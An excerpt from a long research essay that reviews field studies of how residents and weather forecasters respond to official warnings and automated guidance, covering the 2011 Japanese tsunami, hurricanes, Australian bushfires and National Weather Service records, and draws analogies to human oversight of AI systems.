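On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off northeastern Japan caused a tsunami, and the disaster left about 18,500 people dead or missing. The shaking began at 14:46. The Meteorological Agency issued a tsunami warning at 14:49, meeting its three-minute goal. But the first seismic waves were too complicated for the agency to estimate the earthquake's size accurately. It put the magnitude at 7.9 and the expected wave at 3 metres in Iwate Prefecture, where most of the people interviewed for the study below lived. Waves of 10 to 20 metres struck most of the places studied between about 15:20 and 15:35. The agency raised its estimates at 15:14 and 15:30, but the new estimates never reached most residents.

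The agency already had better evidence from a pressure gauge on the seabed, which registered a wave of 5.2 metres at 15:00. That implied about 30 metres at the shore. The data came in live, but the agency treated the gauges as a secondary source and did not use this reading until its third warning, at 15:30. Japanese law allows only the agency to issue tsunami warnings, so nobody else could have issued one based on the reading.

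*Interviewing insights regarding the fatalities* (Ando, Ishida and colleagues, 2013) reports interviews with 150 survivors in six cities, held in April and June 2011, mostly in evacuation shelters. Of these survivors, 97 percent said the shaking was the strongest and longest they had ever felt. High ground was a 5 to 20 minute walk away in most of these places, but only 31 percent went there first. Another 27 percent went to check on relatives or neighbours, 14 percent began tidying up, and 4 percent went to look at the sea.

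Forty-two percent had received no warning. Loudspeakers and the media together prompted only 10 percent of interviewees to leave. A third left after someone else confirmed that they should, 29 percent decided to leave because of the shaking, and 18 percent left when they saw the water coming.

Ando and colleagues found that, of the 103 people who had not left at once, 46 percent had expected a small tsunami, 39 percent had been checking on family or neighbours, and 18 percent had thought they were already high enough. Fifty-two interviewees each gave one or two reasons for expecting the wave to be small or harmless.

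| Reason for expecting a small or harmless tsunami | People citing it, out of 52 |
|---|---|
| The tsunami of 1960 | 27 (52%) |
| Earlier repeated warnings | 22 (42%) |
| Nearby breakwaters | 17 (33%) |
| The warning issued that day | 4 (8%) |

The most common reason on this list is local knowledge. Some residents remembered the 1960 tsunami, caused by an earthquake in Chile, when the sea rose slowly. They used their knowledge of the coast to judge the danger for themselves, as people with local competence are supposed to, but they got it wrong because the tsunami they remembered was much gentler. Trusting their own judgment more would not have made them safer. For an overseer, too, long experience is a good guide only if it includes something like the failure that is about to happen.

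Official information did some harm, but mostly through the record of earlier warnings. The agency had issued 15 tsunami warnings or alerts in the previous four years, and the waves that followed were mostly small or negligible. Only four people blamed the 3-metre estimate issued that day, but this count may understate its effect, since one listener could decide for many others. The president of an ironworks in Kamaishi felt the unusual shaking and heard the 3-metre estimate. He knew that a huge breakwater protected the bay, so he sent his employees home, although there were safe hills directly behind the factory. The tsunami reached 10 metres there. He told the interviewers that he would never have done this if the warning had been more accurate and the authorities had correctly publicised what the breakwater could do.

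Some people died even though they evacuated promptly and followed the official plan. In Takada, a low-lying district of the city of Rikuzen-Takada, officials had designated shelters using hazard maps that assumed much smaller earthquakes. About 70 people took refuge in one of these buildings, the city centre hall, and only 11 survived. Their mistake, if it was one, was to trust a central judgment about which buildings were safe. Elsewhere, people noticed that the plan was failing, which is the closest the study comes to showing error detection. Of the 150 interviewees, 41 percent moved from their first refuge to a higher one, many of them after they saw the height of the wave.

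The district of Hirota, a few kilometres away in the same city, lost 1.9 percent of its population, compared with 16.3 percent in Takada, although the wave was 12 to 15 metres high in both. People in Hirota can see the sea from almost anywhere. In Takada, houses, shops, a railway and breakwaters blocked the view, and several survivors said they had not realised how close to the water they lived. In Hirota, 80 percent of the 20 people interviewed had run uphill straight after the shaking. Seeing a hazard constantly may keep people ready for it regardless of the central forecast. But slopes rise close behind Hirota's narrow lowlands, while Takada spreads over a wide plain, so geography could explain much of the difference.

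*Knowledge Note 2-6*, from the World Bank's disaster-reduction facility (GFDRR), counts about 582,000 survivors among the 602,000 people in the flooded areas of this coast. Fraser, Leonard and colleagues, in *Tsunami Evacuation*, put the survival rate at 96 percent and credit education and planning. Almost nobody had accurate official information, so far more people would have died if residents had generally been unable to act without it.

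Larger surveys support the finding that people watched each other. *Evacuation Decisions during the Great East Japan Earthquake* (2023), which draws on data from 10,384 survivors, found that both the warning system and the share of other people in the city who were leaving influenced the decision to leave. Neighbours can pass on bad judgment as well as good. If everyone on a street waits because the others are waiting, they can seem to depend on officials even though none of them is thinking about officials.

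### Seawalls and the forecast

After the disaster, some people speculated that their relatives had stayed because they trusted the seawall. Troncoso Parady, Tran and Gilmour (2018) tested this in *Of earthquakes, tsunamis and seawalls*, using data from a government survey of survivors. The survey asked people where they had been, whether they had heard the warnings and what they did next. It covered about 6,600 residents of 23 municipalities in Iwate and Miyagi, as Crist reported for Reuters Health. On average, 68 percent had left promptly, but the figure was 78 percent among those who lived within a kilometre of the coast.

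The researchers did not simply compare towns with and without walls. They counted a wall as "effective" only while it was higher than the latest forecast, and the agency issued forecasts 3, 28, 44 and 90 minutes after the earthquake. A 5-metre wall would count while the forecast stood at 3 metres and stop counting once it rose to 6. According to the paper itself, *Effect of seawalls on tsunami evacuation departure* (2018), an effective wall reduced the likelihood of prompt evacuation by 30 percent. Models of the kind they used normally estimate the rate at which people who are still at home leave. If the 30 percent refers to that rate, then in a group where 68 percent would otherwise have left by a certain time, about 55 percent would have done so:

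$$1-(1-0.68)^{0.7} \approx 0.55.$$

Troncoso Parady and colleagues interpret this as a false sense of security. They add that staying could be rational for someone who was certain that the forecast was right and that the wall would hold. If the forecast is 3 metres and the wall is 5 metres, a resident who trusts both will decide to stay, and can die if the tsunami is higher than forecast. Such residents didn't know how wrong a forecast can be, particularly for an event that happens once in a thousand years. They could not have learned this by watching the sea, because it is knowledge about the adviser. People who oversee an AI model likewise need to know how wrong the model can be.

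A weakness in the study's argument is that residents could compare a wall with a forecast only after hearing the forecast, and four in ten of Ando's interviewees had heard no warning. Some of the 30 percent may therefore come from the wall alone, or from other differences between towns with and without high walls. The researchers inferred people's beliefs about the wall from their departure times.

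### When the warning was the only sign, and when few people checked it

On 30 July 2025 a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula sent a tsunami across the Pacific. Residents of Shingu, a coastal city about 2,800 kilometres away in Wakayama Prefecture, felt little or no shaking, so official information was practically their only cue. Authorities issued a tsunami advisory at 08:37, a warning at 09:40 and an evacuation order at 10:51.

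Hasegawa and Takabatake (2026), in *Evacuation Behavior in the Absence of Ground Shaking*, surveyed the city online three months later and obtained 283 valid replies. Of the 52 people who had evacuated, 81 percent had left because of an advisory, a warning or the order. They had nothing else to go on, so their reliance on official information was not a failure of judgment. The same applies to an overseer who can see an AI system's output but nothing of the situation it describes. Practice will not help that person much without an independent source of information.

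Official information was also far from sufficient to make most people leave, since 82 percent of respondents stayed where they were. Many had good reason to stay, because they lived outside the flood zone on the city's hazard map. But even among people who believed they were inside it, only 31 percent left, compared with 11 percent of those who believed they were outside. About a fifth of those who stayed inside the zone said they had given priority to gathering information, which is the behaviour that worried Katada. The wave was about half a metre high, compared with the roughly 14 metres assumed in the hazard map, so staying did them no harm, and they may well remember that next time.

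Evacuees did not wait for officials before going home. The most common reason for returning, given by 37 percent of evacuees, was that they thought the tsunami would no longer come, and 13 percent went back because others were doing so. Residents who left on instruction but returned on a hunch depended on officials only for the decision to leave.

The Hiroshima disaster of 20 August 2014 was close to the opposite case. Intense overnight rain set off landslides at 166 places in the city, and 77 people died. The Meteorological Agency had issued a warning at 21:26 the evening before, and a landslide alert followed at 01:15. The first report of a landslide reached the authorities at 03:21. *Relationship Between Disaster Prevention Weather Information and Residents' Awareness* (Sawada, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with five residents and an analysis of 88 accounts that other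 researchers published in 2015. Only 27 of the 88 people recalled feeling anxious on the evening of the warning. Forty-nine eventually acted to protect themselves, such as by going upstairs, and 32 said they did so because they had seen a landslide or flooding. Hardly any mentioned checking specific weather warnings.

Most of these residents weren't looking for official information, so they cannot have been waiting for it in Katada's sense. Several relied on their own experience. One man in his sixties went outside at 9 p.m. and thought the rain was unlike any he had known, but his 86-year-old mother told him that the mountain had never collapsed in her lifetime, and he went to bed. Another saw rubbish floating down the road at 1 a.m. but wasn't particularly concerned, because the irrigation canal overflowed from time to time. Both men noticed a warning sign and explained it away with local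 knowledge.

### Dependence and its rivals

What people do when an order arrives helps distinguish dependence from normalcy bias. A dependent person waits for the order and then leaves, whereas a person with normalcy bias may stay anyway. The Niigata evidence favours normalcy bias. So does a figure in Osanai (2014), a Japanese article on normalcy bias and the usefulness of disaster information. Over about five years, only 1 to 2 percent of people who received landslide alerts and similar warnings evacuated. It is hard to say that people rely on official information when about 98 percent of them do not do what it recommends. Osanai attributes the low rate partly to normalcy bias, but it may also be low because the alerts cover wide areas where few homes are at risk.

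But Yamori (2009), in *Revisiting the concept of normalcy bias*, argues that the bias is not strong when people actually face an alert, and that it develops afterwards, as they try to make sense of what happened. Anyone who knows that the mountain collapsed will describe the previous evening as a failure to see the obvious. The same objection applies to Katada's evidence. When flooded residents wrote that nobody had told them to leave, they were explaining a loss after the fact and blaming someone else for it. Their explanation may be weak evidence of what they were thinking while the water rose.

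False alarms are a better-supported alternative explanation, since 22 of Ando's 52 interviewees cited earlier warnings. These people had learned to discount the official source, so they were in a sense less dependent on it than they should have been. The nurse at Kaiser Permanente who estimated that half of her alerts were false has the same problem. Discounting an adviser with a poor record is reasonable, but it misled the residents because the record contained many small tsunamis and no large one. In his 2016 lecture, Yamori suggested that people mind a false alarm less when they had a part in the decision. Similarly, people don't usually think a medical check-up they chose was wasted because it found nothing. If he is right, dependence makes false alarms more damaging, and the two explanations would complement each other.

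The simplest explanation is that the warning never came. This clearly applies to many people in 2011, and dependence may have made matters worse for some of them, because people who are used to being warned are in most trouble when no warning comes. Comparing the 63 people who received no warning with those who did would help show whether this happened, but Ando and colleagues do not report which group left first. They do report that 44 of the 150 decided to leave because of the shaking alone, so at least those people did not need official information to make that decision.

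There is also some evidence that central information and local understanding support each other. Takenouchi and colleagues cite surveys by Katada and others in the region north of Tokyo, which found that residents who were more aware of the danger beforehand responded faster to evacuation information. This counts against the simpler idea that official information replaces people's own judgment, but it is consistent with the double bind, since a well-informed person could still be waiting for the order.

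These studies are fairly good evidence that some residents treat the absence of an order as permission to stay. They do not show that this was a major cause of death in any of the disasters. Family ties, memories of milder events, neighbours who stayed and warnings that never arrived all have more direct support as causes. Katada's prediction that better information would deepen dependence has not been tested, because that would require surveying the same towns repeatedly as their warnings improved.

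### What the surveys could not measure

All of these studies questioned only survivors. In 2011 the people who waited longest were presumably the most likely to drown, so the interviews probably understate how long people delayed. Nobody can say which reasons for delay were the deadliest. If people who trusted the 3-metre forecast died more often than people who went to check on their families, the interviews would understate the forecast's harm.

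The surveys are also limited by their reliance on memory. Ando's team reached people within three months, but Sawada's five interviews took place ten years after the landslides, when most of the participants had already told their stories in interviews for a memorial museum. Ando's team also devised their questions after the interviews and picked out the answers from the transcripts. They warn that their sample is too small to represent the whole coast.

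Readiness is hard to measure even without a disaster. Yamori (2019) reports on 110 residents of Okitsu, a coastal district in Kochi Prefecture, after a strong earthquake woke them in March 2014. Within minutes, television and radio announced that there was no danger of a tsunami. Even so, 18 of the 50 people who had taken part in evacuation drills evacuated, as did 25 of the 60 who had not. One person who had missed all 11 recent drills left and urged the neighbours to leave too. This person had heard a lot about disasters from a daughter at the local primary school. A researcher who used drill attendance to measure local competence would have learned almost nothing about who would evacuate.

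The most serious gap in these surveys is that none measured how well residents could judge a river or an earthquake before official warnings became routine, so they cannot show whether warnings weakened that skill. Earlier generations did not always escape in time either. The tsunami of 1896, long before modern warnings, killed about 22,900 people on the same coast, more than the disaster of 2011. The earthquake that caused it radiated unusually weak seismic waves for the size of the tsunami, so people had little sign that a tsunami was coming.

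## Field studies of communities that follow or reject central forecasts

Outside Japan, too, many people stay at home after an evacuation order. Before Hurricane Sandy in 2012, New York City ordered everyone in its evacuation Zone A to leave, but Brown, Parton and colleagues (2016) report in *Evacuation During Hurricane Sandy* that only a small proportion did. In *Determinants of Hurricane Evacuation from a Large Representative Sample*, a survey of 2,557 people on the US Gulf Coast, 36 percent had evacuated. Those who expected a dangerous storm surge or strong winds were more likely to have left, as were people in mobile homes. People clearly still think about their own situation when they have central forecasts, though it is harder to tell whether they judge it well.

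### Why people stay

In a 2025 study from the Yale School of the Environment, Singer and colleagues argued that people who don't evacuate often reason sensibly, but from different information and priorities than officials. According to The Weather Network's *Why don't people evacuate disasters?*, the researchers examined three cases: farmers on Mount Merapi, an Indonesian volcano; Gulf Coast residents who hold "hurricane parties"; and Japanese residents during the floods and mudslides of July 2018. For the hurricane case, they relied on others' research, including a sociologist's interviews with survivors of Hurricane Harvey.

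The Merapi farmers live higher up the volcano than lowland people would dare to, but below the height where they themselves would be afraid. The soil is fertile, and living somewhere dangerous puts pressure on local governments that might otherwise ignore them. These are good reasons to resist permanent relocation, but they do not show that the farmers can tell when an eruption is about to reach them.

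The 2010 eruption of Merapi severely tested that ability. It killed more than 350 people and displaced about 350,000, and Michigan Public (2026) reports that it covered one village in 14 inches of ash. The deputy head of the village's preparedness team said people had not realised how dangerous Merapi was. As with memories of the 1960 tsunami in Japan, local experience did not include an event this large.

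Some people refused to leave for reasons that had little to do with the volcano's behaviour. Mbah Marijan, the mountain's traditional gatekeeper, stayed and died. Inside Indonesia's *Living with Merapi* explains that the order to leave came from the sultan as governor, but Marijan felt bound by his appointment from the sultan as traditional ruler. Several villages lower down would not leave without a supernatural sign, so although they rejected the central warning, they were still waiting for instruction from another source.

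Villagers have since built their own warning system. They use WhatsApp groups, sirens and mosque loudspeakers because the community radio station that used to carry the news closed for lack of money to repair its equipment. Local competence here depends on maintaining equipment as well as on what people know.

People who gathered for hurricane parties during Harvey did not dispute the forecast. They expected to see their homes flood and to help each other rebuild. They differed from officials mainly in how much they valued staying together. In Japan, many residents relied on different information from officials, waiting for a phone call from relatives or a visible change in the landscape. A visible change can be a poor signal to wait for, because a mudslide may give no visible warning before it starts.

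The study makes a good case that staying is not simply reckless, but it does not establish that the information people used was better than the forecast. Because it sampled places where people stayed, it also cannot show whether neighbours who left had known the same things.

Some people who stay have no real choice. MacPherson-Krutsky (2024), in *3 big reasons people defy hurricane evacuation orders and stay behind*, points out that leaving requires a car, fuel money, somewhere to stay and days off work. The review *Communication about environmental health risks* describes interviews with 58 people in Houston shelters after Hurricane Katrina, 93 percent of whom had left only after the storm made landfall. Physical capacity was one influence on their decisions, and some believed that the authorities had issued the orders in a way that favoured affluent neighbourhoods. A record of who obeyed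 would group all of them with Marijan.

### Worldviews and hurricane orders

Another possibility is that people reject orders because they dislike being told what to do. Lazo, Bostrom and colleagues (2015), in *Factors Affecting Hurricane Evacuation Intentions*, tested this with 804 residents of the Miami and Houston-Galveston areas. They asked people how likely they would be to leave, on a scale from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 5 (extremely likely). The average answer was 3.09 if they saw a forecast that a hurricane would hit, and 4.13 if they received an evacuation order. The researchers also measured individualism by asking whether people agreed with statements such as "The government interferes too much in our everyday lives".

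In Florida, people who were one standard deviation more individualist had intentions to evacuate that were 0.14 standard deviations lower after an evacuation order. Individualism made no significant difference after a forecast alone, which suggests that these people were reacting more to the authority than to the storm. In Texas, it made no significant difference in either case. The effect was small even in Florida. Across both states, the corresponding figures were 0.41 for wanting to keep one's family safe and 0.18 for having an evacuation plan.

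Hosansky (2020), in *Individualists are less likely to obey hurricane evacuation orders*, reports a larger effect from a survey of more than 200 people in two of Miami's highest-risk evacuation zones. The survey described a hypothetical Category 4 hurricane, Julia, that might affect Miami within 48 hours (Morss, Demuth and Lazrus, 2016). Respondents with stronger individualist views said they were about 25 percent less likely to evacuate. They also worried less about the storm and had less trust in information from officials and the media. Lazo's team may have found a smaller effect because they adjusted for trust in forecasts and for wanting to keep one's family safe, and individualism may influence evacuation decisions partly through such attitudes.

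Both surveys measured only what people said they would do. If the pattern also holds in real storms, it counts against the idea that sceptical people make good overseers, since someone who discounts an order because it comes from the government will discount correct and incorrect orders alike.

Lazo and colleagues also found that people's own assessments could be badly wrong. On average, respondents put the chance of a major hurricane in their area within a year at 47 percent, but storm records imply about 5 to 7 percent near Miami and 4 percent in eastern Texas. Some respondents may have misunderstood the question. Of those who lived outside an official evacuation zone, 31 percent thought they were inside one. Of those who lived inside, 10 percent thought they were outside and 8 percent did not know. People who thought their house was vulnerable to wind were more likely to say they would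 leave. Thinking it was vulnerable to storm surge had a weaker and less consistent effect, even though emergency managers consider surge the more important reason to go. An evacuation order based on surge maps can correct for people underestimating surge across a whole city at once.

*Hurricane Evacuation Patterns Differ Based on Where the Storm Hits*, from Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health, uses mobile phone records to compare travel before two hurricanes in 2024. Travel out of the region rose by 29 percent in the days before Milton, which mainly hit coastal areas used to hurricanes. Despite emergency declarations and evacuation orders, it rose by only 5 percent before Helene, which did much of its damage inland. Helene killed an estimated 219 people and Milton 32. Most of Helene's victims died in counties with little history of hurricanes, many of which had seen little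 evacuation.

One of the researchers suggests that people inland were more likely to think they were protected. If so, local experience misled them. But the inland areas were also poorer and more spread out, which makes leaving harder. Some deaths also came later, from power cuts and medical emergencies. Phone records show where people went but not why, so they cannot separate these explanations.

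People can trust a warning without obeying it. *Non-evacuation to cyclone shelters and the imperative of implementing disaster-resilient community-based housing* reports a survey of 362 people in which 94 percent expressed confidence in cyclone warnings, compared with 54 percent at the time of Cyclone Gorky in 1991. Yet 37 percent had not evacuated in the most recent severe cyclone. About 18 percent of the sample stayed because they lived in sturdy homes. These residents seem to have believed the forecast and then judged what it meant for their own building, which is close to what an overseer should do with advice.

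### Wanting more from the official app

During Australia's 2019–20 fires, people used a central source heavily but still made many of their own decisions. Between August and February, fires in New South Wales burned 5.5 million hectares, destroyed 2,476 homes and killed 26 people. The state's Rural Fire Service publishes fire locations and warnings through its app, Fires Near Me NSW. In a study the service commissioned on how people had coped, Whittaker, Haynes and colleagues (2021) interviewed 202 people and surveyed another 1,004 online.

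In the survey, 94 percent of permanent residents had downloaded the app. When asked for their most useful source of information, 39 percent named the app and 13 percent named the service's volunteers, the second most common answer. Only 47 percent of residents thought the app's information was up to date, because there were so many fires and they moved so fast. Even so, 78 percent of respondents wanted the app to be their main source in future.

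People increasingly expected detailed information about their own locality in near real time. Whittaker and colleagues concluded from the interviews that people wanted it to make more "responsive" or "timely" decisions, but the researchers worried that it could encourage delay. Someone who can watch a fire approach street by street may put off leaving until the road is closed. Katada had a similar fear about better flood information in Japan, and neither fear has been tested. An official at the fire service told Natural Hazards Research Australia that the community "can't afford to become overly reliant" as warnings improve.

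Other findings suggest that official information supplemented people's own judgment. The fire service issued maps of where fires might spread, and 86 percent of respondents remembered seeing one for their area. About half of those said the map had influenced a decision to leave or to avoid travelling. Over the long season, some residents made fire plans for the first time. Others gave up their plan to stay and defend their homes after seeing what the fires had done elsewhere. But a small number of people went ahead with a trip because their destination lay outside the predicted spread, and said this had given them a false sense of security. They had treated the predicted boundary as the limit of the danger, much as some Japanese residents compared the height of a seawall with that of a forecast wave.

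### What people did when the map was out of date

Kuligowski, Perry and colleagues (2025), in *Predictions in Public*, interviewed 94 people in three parts of Australia with recent fires: Cardinia Shire in Victoria, the Huon Valley in Tasmania, and the southern Australian Capital Territory with neighbouring Snowy Monaro. Some had checked maps 20 to 50 times a day. When an official map did not change for a long time, they turned to other sources, such as satellite hotspot maps, wind apps and community meetings where fire officers explained the maps. They also compared the map with the smoke and embers they could see.

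Residents detected a form of error when they noticed that a map was out of date and lost confidence in it. But when two maps disagreed, they could not always tell which was more current, and some postponed their decisions. Residents also filled gaps by inferring where the fire front was or which way the wind would push it. Kuligowski and colleagues warn that such inferences may be wrong, but they did not compare them with the fires' actual paths.

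In the second half of each interview, participants looked at two maps of the kind their state used. Most had seen similar maps before, but they disagreed about what the triangles marked, how risky the grey burnt areas were, and whether the danger was the same throughout a shaded zone. No map led everyone to pick the same place as the most dangerous. Participants disagreed less about what someone in a dangerous place should do: leave if the route was safe, stay and defend the house, or follow the household's fire plan. Many wanted to confirm a map with another source before relying on it.

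The companion survey in *Predictions in public* (Dootson, McKay and colleagues, 2025) tested maps and warnings for imaginary fires on 3,007 people across Australia, 42 percent of whom had experienced a bushfire. Most understood what the maps were for and how they were meant to respond to the warnings. They had more trouble when a map showed several warning areas or when they could not find their own location on it. Higher-level warnings made people feel more at risk, and what they said they would do largely matched the instructions. In some cases, though, people's five most likely actions included waiting for a firefighter to tell them to leave or for the police to knock. This resembles information dependence, even though Australian fire services tell people to prepare and decide for themselves.

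The maps' effect on people's intentions is less clear. Participants saw each map with a written warning that usually contained the instruction, so they could have given the same answers after reading the text alone. Only the survey for New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory included a map predicting a fire's spread. The evidence that prediction maps alter decisions therefore comes mainly from people who remembered being influenced in 2019–20. Dootson and colleagues also gave people a correct warning and recorded whether they would follow it, so the study did not test whether people would notice that a map was wrong.

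### Officials who translate the forecast

Some communities have local officials between the forecaster and the public. In Luxembourg, national agencies issue weather and flood warnings, and municipalities decide how to respond, with no regional government in between. The law requires municipalities to protect their territory against floods but does not specify how. Municipal officials resemble overseers of AI more closely than ordinary residents do, because they have an assigned role and some authority to act.

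*Warning cultures in practice* (Da Costa, Cloke and colleagues, 2026) reports a focus group of about four and a half hours with ten officials, including the mayor, from a municipality that had flooded badly in July 2021. The officials discussed that flood and then worked through a scenario in which rainfall warnings and river bulletins arrived over three imaginary days.

The town officials had a low opinion of the national warnings. The mayor said that the town had received ten warnings of 100 km/h gusts that never came, and one communications official had deleted the alert app in annoyance. Rainfall totals in litres per square metre did not tell them when to put out sandbags, so they worked that out themselves. The mayor knew that high water takes about seven hours to arrive from one upstream town, and that 15 to 20 litres of rain per square metre could raise the river by about a metre within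 a day. Yellow officially means potential danger and orange means danger, but the town officials took yellow as routine, orange as the time to start preparing, and red as a sign that flooding had already begun.

Da Costa and colleagues call these habits a "shadow system". They involve skill, and a national forecaster is unlikely to know every street that floods before the river bursts its banks. But much of what the officials consulted came from other centres, including the French weather service, commercial apps and a popular independent forecaster. If several of these draw on the same underlying weather model, comparing them is a weaker check than it seems.

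The shadow system also did not lead to early action on 14 July 2021. No decisive national message had arrived by midday, and the municipality delayed its response while people waited for confirmation. "Everybody is still full of hope", the mayor said of that period. The officials insisted that they would now issue a local warning before the national one if they needed to, but they had not yet done so.

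Their knowledge is also fragile. Most of it was unwritten, and colleagues described waiting for the mayor to call and tell them it was time. This is central advice on a smaller scale, and the town could lose the mayor's guidance at the next election. The group also had not noticed that the water authority had changed its warning terms about ten weeks earlier. The study covers one town and relies on what officials said in front of their mayor. It has no record of how often their readings of the river were right, so it shows that they rework central forecasts but not whether they improve them.

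### What compliance can and cannot measure

Most of this research counts how many people did, or would do, what a warning recommended. The count helps emergency managers plan buses and shelters, but it is a poor measure of judgment because it doesn't distinguish people who understand an evacuation order from people who obey it without thinking.

Suppose that 100 households in each of two towns receive an evacuation order. The order is right for 90 households in each town and wrong for the other 10, perhaps because it sends them to a shelter that will flood, as happened in Rikuzen-Takada in 2011.

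| Town | Follow the order when it is right (of 90) | Follow it when it is wrong (of 10) | Overall compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 | 8 | 80% |
| B | 79 | 1 | 80% |

Both towns have the same compliance rate, but people in town A are as likely to follow a wrong order as a right one, while people in town B can nearly always tell the difference. If a refused wrong order counts as a hit and a refused right order as a false alarm, town A scores 0 on the $d'$ scale described earlier and town B scores about 2.4. The rate at which people accept an AI system's recommendations is a weak measure of how well they oversee it for the same reason.

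Refusal is just as ambiguous. Those who refuse include the cyclone survivor in a sturdy house, the Floridian who dislikes government, the family without a car and the gatekeeper of Merapi. Some people who seem to refuse are following instructions. When the fire service told tourists to leave parts of New South Wales, about a third of those notified stayed, and 12 percent said one reason was that police, fire or emergency services had advised them to stay.

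Higher compliance is still usually good, because most orders are worth following. On Merapi, about a thousand times as many people were displaced as killed. The Australian fires destroyed nearly a hundred homes for every person who died, and 78 percent of the people in the study had received official warnings with enough time. Nobody knows exactly how many of these people would have escaped without central forecasts, but villagers cannot see what is happening inside a volcano, and people need to start driving before they can see a hurricane.

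A community can therefore become better at rejecting wrong orders and still lose more lives. A hypothetical town C that refuses all 10 wrong orders but follows only 45 of the 90 right ones leaves 45 households in danger, while town A leaves 18 in danger and sends 8 to the wrong place. People are safer in town A unless following a wrong order is much deadlier than ignoring a right one.

Separating judgment from obedience would require several kinds of data about the same people. To avoid hindsight bias, researchers would need to record how dangerous each person thought the situation was, and what they intended to do, before the order reached them. They would also need to know what happened at each address and whether the person had the means to leave. An order can be right even if nothing happens, because a house with a one-in-ten chance of burning is worth leaving. Researchers would therefore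 have to judge each order by what forecasters could have known when they issued it.

Of the conditions these studies need, a central source that is seriously wrong is the rarest. Many serious errors are warnings that never come or are too mild, so residents have no order to obey and researchers cannot measure compliance. Researchers could use simulations instead. The Australian team already shows residents maps of imaginary fires. It could make some of the maps several hours out of date, add a report of embers falling on the wrong side of the mapped line, and count how many people notice the discrepancy.

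## Records of weather forecasters working with automated guidance

Unlike the residents in the field studies, professional forecasters leave a record of their corrections to automated forecasts. Within days, their agency can compare both the automated forecast and the forecaster's version with the actual weather. The US National Weather Service has long made this comparison, and Huntemann (2015) examined four decades of its temperature and rain forecasts.

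### How a forecast office works

A national centre gathers observations from satellites, balloons and ground stations and runs a computer model that solves the equations of the atmosphere. The raw output has regular errors, such as a temperature that is too high in one town every morning, so a second program uses the model's past errors to correct it. The National Weather Service has routinely issued these corrections, called model output statistics (MOS), since 1972. A newer product, the National Blend of Models, combines several models. Forecasters call all of this automated output guidance.

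A forecaster at a local office loads the guidance into an editing program as a set of maps of variables such as temperature, wind and rain. The forecaster can publish the maps unchanged, switch to another model or redraw parts by hand, for instance because the model is usually wrong over a certain mountain range. According to a training module from UCAR, a consortium of American universities, forecasters sometimes spend up to four hours refining the maps, and forecasts often disagree along the boundaries between offices. Weather does not change at an office boundary, so some of the edits must reflect local habit.

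### Snellman's warning

In January 1977 Leonard Snellman, who headed the scientific services division of the National Weather Service's Western Region, told a conference in Arizona that forecasters were giving up their part in the forecast. *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance* (Snellman, 1977) describes people who came to work, accepted the guidance, put it into words and went home without once using their knowledge of meteorology. Snellman called this "meteorological cancer" because it was spreading slowly. He attributed it partly to incentives, since forecasters who departed from the guidance were usually criticized when they were wrong and seldom praised when they were right.

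Snellman also asked whether a forecaster who simply accepts guidance until a critical situation arises can be expected to perform well in it. He compared this to asking an athlete to win close games without ever practising. Bainbridge made a similar argument about control rooms six years later. Snellman also quoted a letter from J. S. Sawyer, a retired British meteorologist, who regretted that forecasters no longer met each day to discuss the weather map. Sawyer's concern was never-skilling, as he wondered whether new forecasters were acquiring the insight that his generation had gained from those discussions.

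Snellman acknowledged that his evidence of harm was thin. The national centre's 30-hour pressure forecasts improved quickly after computer models arrived in 1958 but stopped improving after 1969. Snellman thought this was probably both because forecasters had begun to contribute less to the forecasts and because the models had stopped improving. Forecasts for Chicago got slightly worse over six years and then recovered, perhaps because MOS had improved.

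He had better evidence from a contest the Western Region began in December 1975, which ranked its offices each week by how much their rain forecasts improved on MOS. The contest used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. Over the previous few winters, the forecasters' lead over MOS had been shrinking. In the first winter of the contest, they issued the best rain probabilities the region had ever published, and for the later parts of the forecast they beat MOS by more than ever before.

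Snellman took this as proof that motivated forecasters could still add a lot. It also suggests that they had not lost much skill, because a ranking can make people try harder but can hardly restore lost expertise within a few months. He had probably found something closer to deference than to deskilling. However, the contest had no comparison group and lasted only one winter. Most of these forecasters had presumably learned the job before MOS existed, so the contest could not show what would happen to people who had always worked with it.

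### Less time for diagnosis

By January 2004, when as many as 200 people from across the profession attended a forum in Seattle, the concern had shifted from forecasters' motivation to their time. Stuart, Market and colleagues (2006), in *The Future of Humans in an Increasingly Automated Forecast Process*, report that offices had moved since the late 1990s from writing text forecasts to filling in gridded databases. Forecasters said that producing graphics and text could now take up most of the job and leave less time for diagnosis, which means working out what the atmosphere is doing and why. A forecaster who is short of time will rely on the guidance even without trusting it more. The forum collected opinions, however, and nobody there had measured how forecasters spent their shifts.

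One proposal was for meteorologists to become "forecast managers". They would let the forecast run itself, much as an airliner does, and intervene at critical moments. If the computers failed altogether, they would go back to traditional forecasting. This plan depends on people keeping a skill that their daily work would no longer use, which was Snellman's point about the athlete. Stuart and colleagues recommend training in both meteorology and production throughout a forecaster's career, but they also found that forecasters lacked time for training.

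### Forecasters against raw models

The strongest evidence that forecasters improve on guidance comes from the Weather Prediction Center, a national office in Maryland. Novak, Bailey and colleagues (2014), in *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*, compared its forecasts with the models its staff had used. For heavy rain, meaning at least an inch in 24 hours, they used the threat score:

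$$\text{threat score} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses} + \text{false alarms}}.$$

Over two decades, the forecasters' day-ahead scores were 20 to 40 percent better than those of the two main American models. One of these models scored 0.25 in 2012, so a score 20 to 40 percent better would be 0.30 to 0.35. The European model was better than the American ones, and the forecasters beat it by 5 to 15 percent.

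These comparisons used raw model output, before any statistical correction. The forecasters also had more recent information, because they issued their forecast five to seven hours after the American models' output arrived. Novak and colleagues therefore added a harder test by comparing the forecasters with an automated blend that combined several models, corrected their biases and came out about an hour before the human forecast. In 2012 the blend and the forecasters did not differ significantly in accuracy, even for rainfall of three inches or more. For maximum temperatures five to seven days ahead, a bias-corrected average of European model runs was significantly more accurate than the forecasters.

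Beyond 36 hours, the forecasters' rain forecasts relied almost entirely on blending models by judgment, which suggests how they had beaten the raw models. Most of the human advantage disappeared once software learned to blend models too. That could have happened even if the forecasters were still as good at blending as before.

### Forecasters against statistical blends

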